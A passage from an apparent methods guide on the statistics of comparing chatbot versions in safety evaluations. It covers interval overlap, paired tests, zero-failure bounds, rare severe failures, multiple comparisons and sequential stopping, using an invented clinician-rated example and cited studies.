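The square root of the sum of the squared standard errors is always smaller than the sum of the standard errors, just as the long side of a right-angled triangle is shorter than the other two sides together. Adding the standard errors allows for both estimates being far off in opposite directions at once, which rarely happens.

In the invented example, the standard errors are 5.9 and 4.6 points. A difference of more than 14.7 points would be statistically significant, but the confidence intervals would overlap unless the difference exceeded 20.6 points. The observed difference of 15 points is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

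If the standard errors are equal, intervals that just touch are $2 \times 1.96/\sqrt{2} = 2.77$ standard errors of the difference apart, which gives a p-value of 0.006. The p-value for other kinds of bar follows in the same way:

| Bars that just touch | Length of each arm | Difference divided by its standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% intervals | 1.96 standard errors | 2.77 | 0.006 |
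| 83% intervals | 1.39 standard errors | 1.96 | 0.05 |
| Standard-error bars | 1 standard error | 1.41 | 0.16 |

Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared the overlap rule with the standard test. The test finds a significant difference whenever two independent intervals don't overlap, and sometimes when they do. The rule therefore misses more real differences than the test does. With equal standard errors, a study with 80% power under the test would have only about 51% under the overlap rule. They advise against the rule for formal testing unless the analyst knows its faults and lacks the information for a better method.

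*Inference by Eye* (Cumming and Finch, 2005) gives a rule for readers who have only a chart. For two independent groups, the p-value is about 0.05 when the 95% intervals overlap by half the average arm, where an arm is the distance from the estimate to one end of its interval. Each group needs at least ten results, and neither arm should be more than twice as long as the other. The ordinary intervals for the invented rates, 18% to 42% and 6% to 24%, overlap by 5.6 points, or 0.54 of an average arm. The rule therefore puts the p-value close to 0.05, and the calculated value is 0.045.

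### Intervals of about 83%

To make the overlap rule work for independent samples, an evaluator can shorten the bars. Each arm should be $k$ standard errors long, where

$$k\,(\text{SE}_1 + \text{SE}_2) = 1.96\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}$$

With equal standard errors, $k$ is $1.96/\sqrt{2}$, or 1.39, which corresponds to a confidence level of about 83%. *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals* (Payton, Greenstone and Schenker, 2003) examines this approach for situations where no standard test exists.

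MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checked that the rule also works for lopsided intervals. They repeatedly drew two samples from the same population, 10,000 times for each of 48 populations. In a typical case, the 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, so the overlap rule gave false positives in only 0.5% of comparisons instead of 5%. The 84% intervals overlapped 95.4% of the time, which is about right. (The paper gives 1.372 as the multiplier for an 84% interval, but that multiplier gives 83%. The correct one is 1.405.)

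For the invented data, the 83% intervals run from 22% to 38% and from 9% to 21%. They barely miss overlapping, which agrees with the unpaired test. If one standard error were three times the other, 88% intervals would be needed to match the test.

Shared prompts break even this rule. When both versions answer the same prompts, the standard error of the difference also depends on the correlation $r$ between their verdicts:

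$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}$$

With the invented correlation of 0.34, the bars would have to be 75% intervals. The level needed depends on the correlation, which varies between pairs of versions and isn't visible in a chart of separate rates.

For example, suppose again that the old version is unsafe on 18 prompts and the new one on 9, but vary how many prompts they share:

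| Prompts on which both are unsafe | Discordant prompts favouring the new and old versions | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 and 0 | 0.004 |
| 6 (the invented data) | 12 and 3 | 0.035 |
| 0 | 18 and 9 | 0.12 |

All three rows would produce the same chart. Cumming and Finch therefore call separate intervals "irrelevant" for paired data and tell readers to look at the interval for the difference.

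Researchers often miss this distinction. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked journal authors to adjust a figure until two averages with error bars were just significantly different. The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions and didn't appreciate why it matters whether the averages are independent.

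### Separate intervals can mislead too

Once the analysis accounts for the 20 scenarios, the p-value in the invented example rises to between 0.10 and 0.14. A reader who concluded from the overlapping intervals that the difference wasn't significant would therefore have been right, but only by luck, because checking for overlap is a poor test of significance and the intervals didn't account for the scenarios.

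If the evaluator instead makes the mistake of treating the three clinicians' ratings as 180 independent results for each version, the same data produce intervals that don't overlap. The clinicians rated the old version's responses unsafe 56 times and the new version's 29 times, so the 95% intervals run from 25% to 38% for the old version and from 11% to 22% for the new one. The chart looks more convincing than the one based on panel verdicts, although the evaluator has tested no more prompts.

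Neuroscientists call this error pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* recommends reporting the number of independent samples as the sample size and listing the number of observations separately. In the invented evaluation, that would mean reporting 20 scenarios, 60 prompts and 180 ratings per version.

### Checking one score against the other's interval

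Another shortcut is to check whether one version's score lies inside the other version's 95% interval. This treats the first score as exact, so it finds too many differences, whereas the overlap rule finds too few. If the two scores are independent and equally precise, a score at the edge of the other's interval differs from the other score by only $1.96/\sqrt{2} = 1.39$ standard errors of the difference. The p-value is 0.17, so a reader using this shortcut would find a difference between two equally safe versions about one time in six.

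*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare people with 13 embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It counted a model as significantly different, at p < 0.05, if the model's score fell outside the 95% interval for human performance. When classifying 45 online comments as toxic or not, people scored 73.3%, with an interval from 59.0% to 84.0%. The best model scored 86.7%, so the paper marks the difference as significant.

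If the model's score means 39 correct answers out of 45, an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.11. People and models classified the same comments, so a paired test would be better, but its p-value could be from 0.03 to 0.24, depending on how many of the same mistakes they made. Some of the paper's other differences, such as 75% against 46% for classifying emotions, are large enough that the choice of test doesn't matter.

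Checking a score against an interval is correct when the score is a fixed number, such as a 20% limit the developer set in advance, but wrong when the score comes from another sample.

By the same arithmetic, about 83% of future estimates from studies of the same size are expected to fall inside a published 95% interval, because the new estimates vary as well as the old one. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* includes the belief that the share is 95% in a list of false beliefs. An evaluator who repeats a test on new prompts and gets a result outside the old interval shouldn't assume that the model has changed.

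### Beating a baseline when the other version does not

If candidate update A is significantly safer than the current version and candidate update B is not, it doesn't follow that A is safer than B, as Gelman and Stern (2006) explain in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

A blog post by Gelman with almost the same title gives an example. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another estimates 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first result is clearly significant (p = 0.012) and the second clearly isn't. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} = 14.1$, so it could easily be due to chance.

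Two results can have p-values that are far apart and still not differ significantly from each other. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a p-value of 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which many would consider strong evidence. The results are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the p-value for the difference between them is about 0.28.

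The calculation changes slightly for the two updates because both are compared with the same current version, whose unsafe rate cancels out when the developer subtracts one improvement from the other. If A lowers the unsafe rate by 25 points and B by 10, A's rate minus B's is −15 points. If the rates for all three versions were independent and equally precise, the standard error of this difference would be 10 instead of 14.1, and the p-value would be 0.13. The developer should compare A and B directly, prompt by prompt.

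### Reading "not significant" as "equally safe"

The clustered analysis of the invented data gives an interval from −32 to +2 points, which includes zero. If the two versions had swapped results, with the new one unsafe on 18 prompts and the old one on 9, the interval would run from −2 to +32, which also includes zero. A developer could then truthfully report "no significant difference in safety" about an update that had produced twice as many unsafe responses and would fail an equivalence test with the 5-point margin.

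Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial that made this mistake when comparing the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which left a 5% chance of a significant result if a worthwhile difference existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

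A series of non-significant results doesn't prove equality either. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. The individual results had long delayed recognition of the treatment's value. Likewise, a developer who runs a small safety test on every release could collect many non-significant results while the model slowly becomes less safe.

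### Mistaking standard errors for confidence intervals

A standard-error bar extends one standard error either side of the estimate. In a large sample, this makes it roughly a 68% confidence interval, about half as long as a 95% one. For the invented data, the standard-error bars would run from 24% to 36% and from 10% to 20%. These bars don't overlap, but the 95% intervals do. A reader who mistook the standard-error bars for 95% intervals would think the evidence was much stronger than it is.

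According to Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the error bars in AI companies' charts, when there are any, mostly show standard errors and often lack a clear label. Scale AI labels the bars on its full leaderboard only as a "range". Anthropic labelled some recent bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", so readers can't tell whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals. The only report Arawjo found with 95% intervals as error bars came from the evaluation group METR, which labelled them clearly.

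Biologists have the same problem. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite editorial advice*, an audit of papers in two journals, found that about 80% of those with error bars used standard errors. In a separate audit of a third journal, about 13% of papers with error bars didn't define them.

If error bars are labeled "standard error", doubling their length gives approximate 95% intervals. For two independent groups, Cumming and Finch add that the p-value is about 0.05 when the gap between the bars equals the average of the two standard errors. Doubling isn't enough for very small samples. If an evaluator plots the average of three clinicians' unsafe rates, with a standard error calculated from those three numbers, the bars show only a 58% interval. They would have to be 4.3 times as long to show a 95% interval.

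### How often benchmark papers test differences

Arawjo also writes that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical tests. The figure comes from *Measuring what Matters* (2025), in which Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed papers that introduced new benchmarks for language models. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522, and 29 experts then selected and reviewed the final 445.

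The review found that 16.0% of the papers, or about 71, "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". Elsewhere, it shortens this to "statistical testing", as Arawjo does. The original wording also covers papers that gave only error bars, so the share that tested a difference may be lower than 16.0%.

The figure is also less precise than its decimal place suggests. Two reviewers read a random sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately across all the categorical questions (a kappa-type statistic of 0.52). The review covers papers published up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review. Only 13% of the papers used human ratings. The review is therefore good evidence that researchers who build benchmarks often neglect uncertainty, but it can't show how often developers test the difference between two versions with expert raters.

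### What to plot instead

Plotting the version difference itself is the simplest way to prevent most of these misreadings. For the invented evaluation, the chart would have a horizontal axis in percentage points, a dot at −15 and a 95% interval from −32 to +2, or from −34 to +4 if it also allows for differences between raters. Vertical lines would mark zero and the margin at +5, so readers could see that the interval crosses zero but stops short of the margin. Small dots at −8, −17 and −20 could show the version difference for each of the three clinicians.

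The two unsafe rates still belong in the chart's caption or a table, because the difference is hard to judge without them. If the evaluator wants to plot the rates with bars that readers can compare, *Making the Error Bar Overlap Myth a Reality* (Corotto, 2020) explains John Tukey's idea of making each arm half as long as the smallest significant difference. With clustering, the smallest significant difference here is 17.4 points, so each arm would be 8.7 points long. The bars would run from 21% to 39% and from 6% to 24%, and their overlap would correctly show that the rates don't differ significantly. The caption has to explain these bars, since they aren't confidence intervals for the separate rates.

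Any bar with sharp ends encourages readers to treat values just inside and just outside it as completely different. Arawjo suggests a solid bar for the 95% interval that fades out through the 99% and 99.9% intervals. For the clustered invented data, the 99% interval runs from −39 to +9, so the faded part would cross the margin, showing that the data support non-inferiority at the usual 95% level but not at 99%.

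## Rare and severe failures

The hypothetical evaluation counts every unsafe response equally, whether it leaves out a crisis hotline or encourages suicide. The worst failures are usually also the rarest, so a test of 60 prompts may not produce any.

### What zero failures prove

If the new version produced no severe failures on 60 prompts, the ordinary formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues show that this happens in practice, on a test of tool use with 20 questions. The evaluator can instead calculate how high the true rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If each response has a probability $p$ of being a severe failure and the prompts are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

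$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 60 prompts, the exact bound is 4.9% and the rule gives 5%. (With the stricter 2.5% error rate used for claims in earlier sections, the bound would be 6.0%.)

| Failure-free independent prompts | Upper bound | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% |
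|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% | 98% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% | 94% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% | 74% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Almost 0% | 5% |

A version that fails severely on one prompt in a hundred would get through 60 prompts without a severe failure more than half the time. Kaur (2026) calls this false certification in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Keeping the probability of false certification below 5% takes 299 prompts if the true rate of severe failure is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

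These bounds assume independent prompts. If the three prompts from each of the 20 invented scenarios always succeed or fail together, the evaluator has only 20 independent results, and the bound is 13.9%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) had the same choice of unit when it tested an evaluation method for false alarms. It found none in either 20 components or 54 finer units, and based its safety claim on the components' bound of 13.9% rather than the finer units' 5.4%. The correct bound for the invented scenarios probably lies between 4.9% and 13.9%, but a test without failures has no variation from which to estimate the correlation between prompts. The evaluator has to use a correlation from earlier data or report the higher figure.

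*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. It was higher where surgeons had reported fewer cases, which doesn't mean those operations were more dangerous. Likewise, a new version with no failures on 60 prompts has a higher bound than an old version with none on 600, but it isn't necessarily less safe.

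*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients described their symptoms to Google's AMIE chatbot before an urgent-care appointment. A doctor watched each conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, which puts the upper bound on the rate of such stops at 3.0%. But the chatbot may still have made mistakes, because a doctor could let a conversation continue and correct them afterwards. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental-health complaints, so the bound doesn't apply to users in psychological distress.

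If a panel recognises only 80% of severe failures, the bound for 60 clean prompts rises from 4.9% to 4.9/0.8, or 6.1%.

### Comparing versions when failures are rare

Suppose the old version fails severely on 3 of the 60 prompts and the new one on none. This looks like a complete fix, but three discordant prompts would all favour the same version one time in four if the versions were equally safe, so the exact p-value is 0.25. With $d$ discordant prompts that all favour one version, the exact two-sided p-value is

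$$\frac{2}{2^d}$$

The smallest two-sided p-value the exact test can give is 0.0625 with five discordant prompts and 0.031 with six, so the test cannot reach the 5% level with fewer than six. The mid-p version halves these values, so it needs at least five. If the prompts are grouped into scenarios, and those within a scenario succeed or fail together, the exact test needs at least six discordant scenarios.

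If the old version fails severely on 1% of prompts and the new one never does, the evaluator needs about 790 independent prompts for an 80% chance of seeing at least six failures. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes many more. Kaur calculates that this requires 4,670 prompts per version for 80% power in a two-sided test. Using the same prompts for both versions could reduce this to about 1,560 at best, if the new version failed only on prompts where the old one also failed.

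Finding no severe failures in either version also doesn't show that their severe failure rates are equal. If neither version fails severely on 60 prompts, the new one could still have a severe failure rate of almost 5%. That might satisfy a 5-point margin, but hardly anyone would accept one extra severe failure in every 20 responses. The margin for severe failures has to be much smaller than the margin for all unsafe responses, so testing it takes far more prompts.

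*PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, shows how to report a sparse result. Human raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 cases under one experimental condition and in 1 of 72 for the unmodified models, a difference of 6.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.6 to +15.7, p = 0.12). The paper presents these counts as hypothesis-generating and doesn't claim that the condition made the models less safe. That is the right reading, although a sixfold difference is a good reason to run a larger test.

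### No failures in English, 35 in other languages

A small test can still find a clear difference if failures are common enough in one of the conditions. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. A program translated the English requests into five other languages, and the classifier Llama-Guard-3-1B labelled every response safe or unsafe. Gaikwad excluded requests for copyrighted text because the model couldn't write fluent song lyrics in some of the languages, leaving 75 requests.

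English produced no unsafe responses. The other languages produced 35 in 375, or 9.3%:

| Language | Unsafe responses to 75 prompts | Exact paired p-value against English |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 7 | 0.016 |
| Swahili | 8 | 0.008 |
| Bengali | 8 | 0.008 |
| Yoruba | 7 | 0.016 |
| Tagalog | 5 | 0.06 |

The p-values in this table can be calculated from the failure counts, because no prompt failed in English and so every prompt that failed in another language is discordant. Tagalog has only five such prompts, too few for its exact test to reach significance.

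Gaikwad instead pooled the five languages and reported a one-sided p-value of 0.0013 from Fisher's exact test. That test assumes the 450 responses are independent, but they come from the same 75 requests in six languages. A calculation that accounts for the shared requests supports the same conclusion. If language made no difference, a request's only failure would be equally likely to occur in any of the six languages, so the chance that it was not in English would be 5/6. If the 35 failures came from 35 different requests, the chance that none was in English would be $(5/6)^{35}$, or 0.0017. If several languages failed on the same request, the chance would be even smaller.

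The counts therefore support the claim that the classifier labelled responses to these requests unsafe more often in the other languages than in English. They don't show that the model is safe in English, where the upper bound is 3.9%. The totals for the other five languages range only from 5 to 8, which is too close to rank them.

Classifier errors alone could explain the higher rates in those languages. If the classifier never mislabelled a safe English response but mislabelled about 9% of safe responses in the other languages, the results would look the same even if the model were equally safe in all of them. Gaikwad acknowledges that the study didn't check for such errors, and that no Yoruba speaker had verified the six unsafe labels behind one of its highest rates. Gaikwad also calls the rates a lower bound because machine translation loses local slang and cultural references, but that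 doesn't follow when the classifier's errors could push the rates in either direction. Native speakers could check all 35 flagged responses and a sample of the others in a few hours.

### Learning more from few prompts

An evaluator who can't run hundreds of prompts can try to get more information from each one, but every method for doing this relies on an extra assumption.

Harder prompts produce more failures, so a clean result is more informative. What matters is how well the prompts separate safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign that would produce a harmful response from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single clean campaign is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both, a clean result would reveal nothing. (An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the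 last response, has run one trial, not a hundred.)

Harder prompts, however, do not represent ordinary use. Suppose severe failures are ten times as common on the hard prompts as in ordinary use. Finding none on 299 hard prompts would then bound the ordinary rate at 0.1% instead of 1%. But the evaluator has to assume that the factor of ten also holds for the new version, which may have been trained on similar hard prompts and still fail on ordinary ones. Without some such assumption, a clean result on hard prompts puts no limit on the rate of severe failures in ordinary use.

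Collecting several responses per prompt helps to find intermittent failures. If a prompt produces a severe failure one time in ten, one response has a 10% chance of revealing it and ten responses have a 65% chance. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts. With three responses per prompt, 82% of the prompt-model pairs showed no failures. With 20 to 100 responses, some of these pairs failed occasionally. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing underestimates the risk. It does underestimate how many prompts can fail, but one response per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate.

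Sampling more responses per prompt also doesn't replace adding more prompts. If the new version gave ten safe responses to each of 60 prompts, treating the 600 responses as independent would give a bound of 0.5%, but this is correct only if every prompt has the same failure rate. If some prompts always fail and the rest never do, the nine extra responses per prompt add no information and the bound is still 4.9%. Kaur found a related ambiguity in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. Readers can calculate the share of prompts with a failure but not the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience.

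A Bayesian prior can add information from outside the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see on a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the 95% bound falls to 0.11%. Reaching that figure without a prior would take about 2,700 patients with no reactions, so the lower bound comes almost entirely from assuming that the new agent resembles the old one. A similar prior for a chatbot update would assume that the new version is about as safe as the old one, which is what the evaluation is supposed to test.

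Several priors are meant to express no opinion, and they give different bounds when there are no failures, so using one doesn't solve the problem. For 0 failures out of 60, the 95% upper bound is 4.8% with a uniform prior and 3.1% with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice.

### Severity scores and a limit on the worst failures

Severity scores can detect a general improvement with fewer prompts than safe-or-unsafe verdicts. But using them to learn about severe failures assumes that mild and severe failures rise and fall together, which they may not. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports on an OpenAI training method that teaches models to give safe partial help instead of simply refusing. When a model graded responses to malicious prompts on a four-level scale, high-severity responses had become less common and low-severity ones more common. Another update could make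 severe failures more common and mild ones less common.

Suppose the panel in the invented evaluation had scored every response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous), with scores of 3 or more counting as unsafe:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Unsafe | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 30 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 18 | 1.92 |
| New version | 42 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1.62 |

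The new version has half as many unsafe responses and a better mean score, but four dangerous responses instead of one. The mean doesn't show this increase because 12 responses moving from a score of 2 to 1 offset three moving from 1 to 5.

Heavier weights for severe failures can reverse the result. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. Applied to scores of 3, 4 and 5, these weights give the old version a total of 76 and the new version 115, so the new version now looks worse. But choosing weights means judging how many mild harms are as bad as one severe harm. The NOHARM team chose its weights to keep the ranking of models stable, and a stable ranking doesn't show that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones.

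A separate limit on severe failures avoids having to trade them against mild ones. The plan could require the new version to have a mean score no worse than the old one's and no responses scored 5. The new version would pass the first condition and fail the second. The rule for combining raters' scores also matters, because an average can hide a severe rating. Scores of 5, 1 and 1 average only 2.3. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated potential harm on a five-level scale from none to death, and the team resolved disagreements between two raters by using the more severe rating.

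A limit on the severe failure rate is useful even when the data can't show that severe failures have increased. If the new version had four severe failures and the old version had one, the p-value for the difference would be at least 0.25. But four failures in 60 independent prompts would put the new version's severe failure rate above 2.3%, with one-sided 95% confidence, which is enough to show that it breaks a limit of 1%. Showing that a version meets that limit would take at least 299 prompts. A rule of no severe failures in 60 prompts is therefore only a rough check. It would reject a version with a true rate of 5% about 95% of the time, but pass one with a rate of 1% slightly more often than not.

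## Several categories, versions and looks at the data

An evaluator who sets a separate limit on severe failures has two results to report instead of one, and every extra result is another chance to make a false claim. Most evaluations produce more than two results, because developers want results for each kind of risk, look at the data before the study ends, and test several candidate versions.

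Suppose two versions are equally safe in ten categories, and the evaluator runs an independent test at the 5% level in each. The chance of at least one significant difference is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. The chance of at least one false finding that favours the new version is 22%.

Suppose also that the 20 scenarios in the invented evaluation cover five categories, with four scenarios (12 prompts) in each:

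| Category | Old version unsafe | New version unsafe | Version difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | −42 points |
| Delusions | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | −25 points |
| Eating disorders | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | −25 points |
| Mania | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | −8 points |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 | +25 points |

The evidence is weak both for the suicide result, which the developer might want to announce, and for the emotional reliance result, which a critic might want to announce. All five discordant prompts about suicide favour the new version, but the exact p-value would be 0.06 even if the prompts were unrelated and this were the only category tested.

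### Holm's method

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Sture Holm's method from 1979 gives the same protection and finds more real differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here is how it might work in a larger study:

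| Category | p-value | Threshold | Significant? | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.010 | Yes | 0.020 |
| Delusions | 0.012 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes | 0.048 |
| Eating disorders | 0.020 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 | No | 0.060 |
| Mania | 0.024 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | No | 0.060 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.400 | 0.05 | No | 0.400 |

Four categories would have been significant without a correction, and only one with the Bonferroni correction. Mania would have met its own threshold, but the procedure had already stopped. Each adjusted p-value is the original multiplied by the number of tests remaining, and it can't be lower than the one above it, which is why two categories share 0.060.

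Holm's method works even when the tests are related. If three of the five null hypotheses are true, the procedure can reject at most the two false ones before it tests a true one, so the threshold for the first true one is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most 5%.

The July 2026 paper on *evalci* applies this method to the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. These were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B's lead of 1.0 over Nemotron-4 340B, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead of 1.3 over Llama 3 8B.

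Ordinary unpaired tests on these gaps give p-values between about 0.02 and 0.03, so each would have been significant without the correction. Correcting for only the eight neighbouring pairs would have made no difference, because the same three tests would still have come last in Holm's procedure. More importantly, only the models' overall scores were public, which ruled out a paired test. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive, so the paper reasonably calls three an upper bound (assuming that the questions are otherwise independent). Still, a few dozen prompts cannot resolve a gap of one point when 14,042 questions barely do.

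### No less safe in every category

A developer who wants to claim non-inferiority in every category does not need to correct for multiple tests, because every category must pass and adding categories can only make that harder. If the claim is false, the new version is worse by at least the margin in at least one category. The developer can then make the claim only if that category passes its test, which happens at most 2.5% of the time.

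Requiring every category to pass lowers the power of the overall comparison. If each of five tests has 80% power and the results are independent, the chance that all five pass is $0.8^5$, or 33%. The chance is somewhat higher when the same clinicians rate every category, because a rater-by-version effect moves all the results together. For an 80% chance overall with independent results, each test needs about 96% power, which takes 72% more prompts than 80% power does. With a 5-point margin, equally safe versions and a quarter of prompts discordant, the total across the five categories is about 6,700 independent prompts.

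If emotional reliance fails and the developer instead claims non-inferiority in the other four categories, that claim does need a correction, because the developer chose those categories based on the results.

One plan can include both non-inferiority and superiority claims if the evaluator tests non-inferiority first, in every category. The evaluator goes on to test superiority only if every category passes, and only in a few categories named beforehand, using Holm's method for the superiority tests alone. The overall error rate doesn't increase, because if some category is truly worse by the margin, the evaluator will rarely get past the first stage, and if none is, only the second stage can produce a false claim.

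### When pooling hides a regression

With only four scenarios per category, the standard error of each category's difference is about 17 points, so part of the spread between −42 and +25 is luck. A hierarchical model allows for this by moving each category's estimate $\hat D_c$ towards the overall average $\bar D$, which statisticians call partial pooling:

$$\text{pooled estimate} = \bar D + w(\hat D_c - \bar D), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

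Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true differences between categories. Its estimate from the invented data is about 19 points, which makes $w$ about 0.54. The estimate for suicide moves from −42 to −29, and the one for emotional reliance from +25 to +7.

On average over many categories, pooled estimates are more accurate than separate ones. But pooling also pulls a category that really is different towards the rest, and five categories are too few to estimate $\tau$ well. If the evaluator used a prior that put $\tau$ near 5 points, the pooled estimate for emotional reliance would be −12 points. The evaluator would then report the new version as safer in that category, even though it gave four times as many unsafe responses there as the old one.

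The choice of categories can also hide a regression. Pilditch (*Knowing When to Stop*, 2026) recommends separate groups for every factor that may affect performance, and warns that coarser groups may obscure differences. For a safety evaluation, it makes sense to publish the separate estimates beside the pooled ones. A rise of 25 points on 12 prompts is a good reason to write more scenarios about emotional reliance, though it doesn't prove a regression.

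### Looking before the end

Suppose an evaluator rates 12 prompts, tests for a difference, and adds another 12 whenever the result isn't significant. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often perceive this as a legitimate way to increase power. But each test is another chance of a false positive. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the error rates for equally spaced looks at growing data, along with a stricter level for each look that brings the total back to 5%:

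| Number of looks | False positives if each look uses the 5% level | Level at each look for 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Adding raters until the result is significant has the same effect. The inflation is probably smaller, because the prompts stay the same and each result resembles the last.

A plan with stricter significance levels at scheduled looks is called a group-sequential design. Pocock's version uses the same level at every look. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains that O'Brien and Fleming's version requires much stronger evidence at early looks. With five looks, its p-value thresholds are about 0.000005, 0.001, 0.008, 0.023 and 0.041.

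The choice of rule can decide the result. In Pocock's example, a trial compared two drug combinations for lymphoma, and tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value at the fifth look was 0.04, which is inconclusive under Pocock's rule but would just have met O'Brien and Fleming's final threshold. The evaluator therefore has to choose the rule beforehand.

O'Brien and Fleming's rule suits small safety evaluations better, because results from the first dozen prompts are unreliable anyway and the final test loses little power. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, allowing for one early look raised the maximum sample size from 500 per group to at most 519.

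*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's method to comparisons of AI models. It lists the method's assumptions: independent observations, a roughly normal test statistic and a number of looks fixed in advance. Clinicians' ratings fit the first two poorly, so each batch should contain whole scenarios, and the test at each look should allow for clustering.

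Stopping when the interval is narrow enough, instead of when the result is significant, avoids most of the bias. Pilditch's software does this for repeated tests of AI models, and in nine trials it would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs with little change in the scores. But the interval for a rate is narrowest near zero, so a lucky streak without failures could end a safety test too soon. If the measured rate is below 1%, the software treats the interval as five times wider than it is, a precaution designed for models that rarely succeed at a task but that would also suit tests where failures are rare.

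Looking at the data midway can make the final test less reliable, even if the evaluator can't tell which version is which. EMA warns that recalculating the sample size from blinded data can substantially inflate the error rate of non-inferiority and equivalence tests, unless the analysis uses special methods. An evaluator who plans to count discordant prompts midway and then extend the study should use simulation to check whether this inflates the error rate.

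### Confidence sequences

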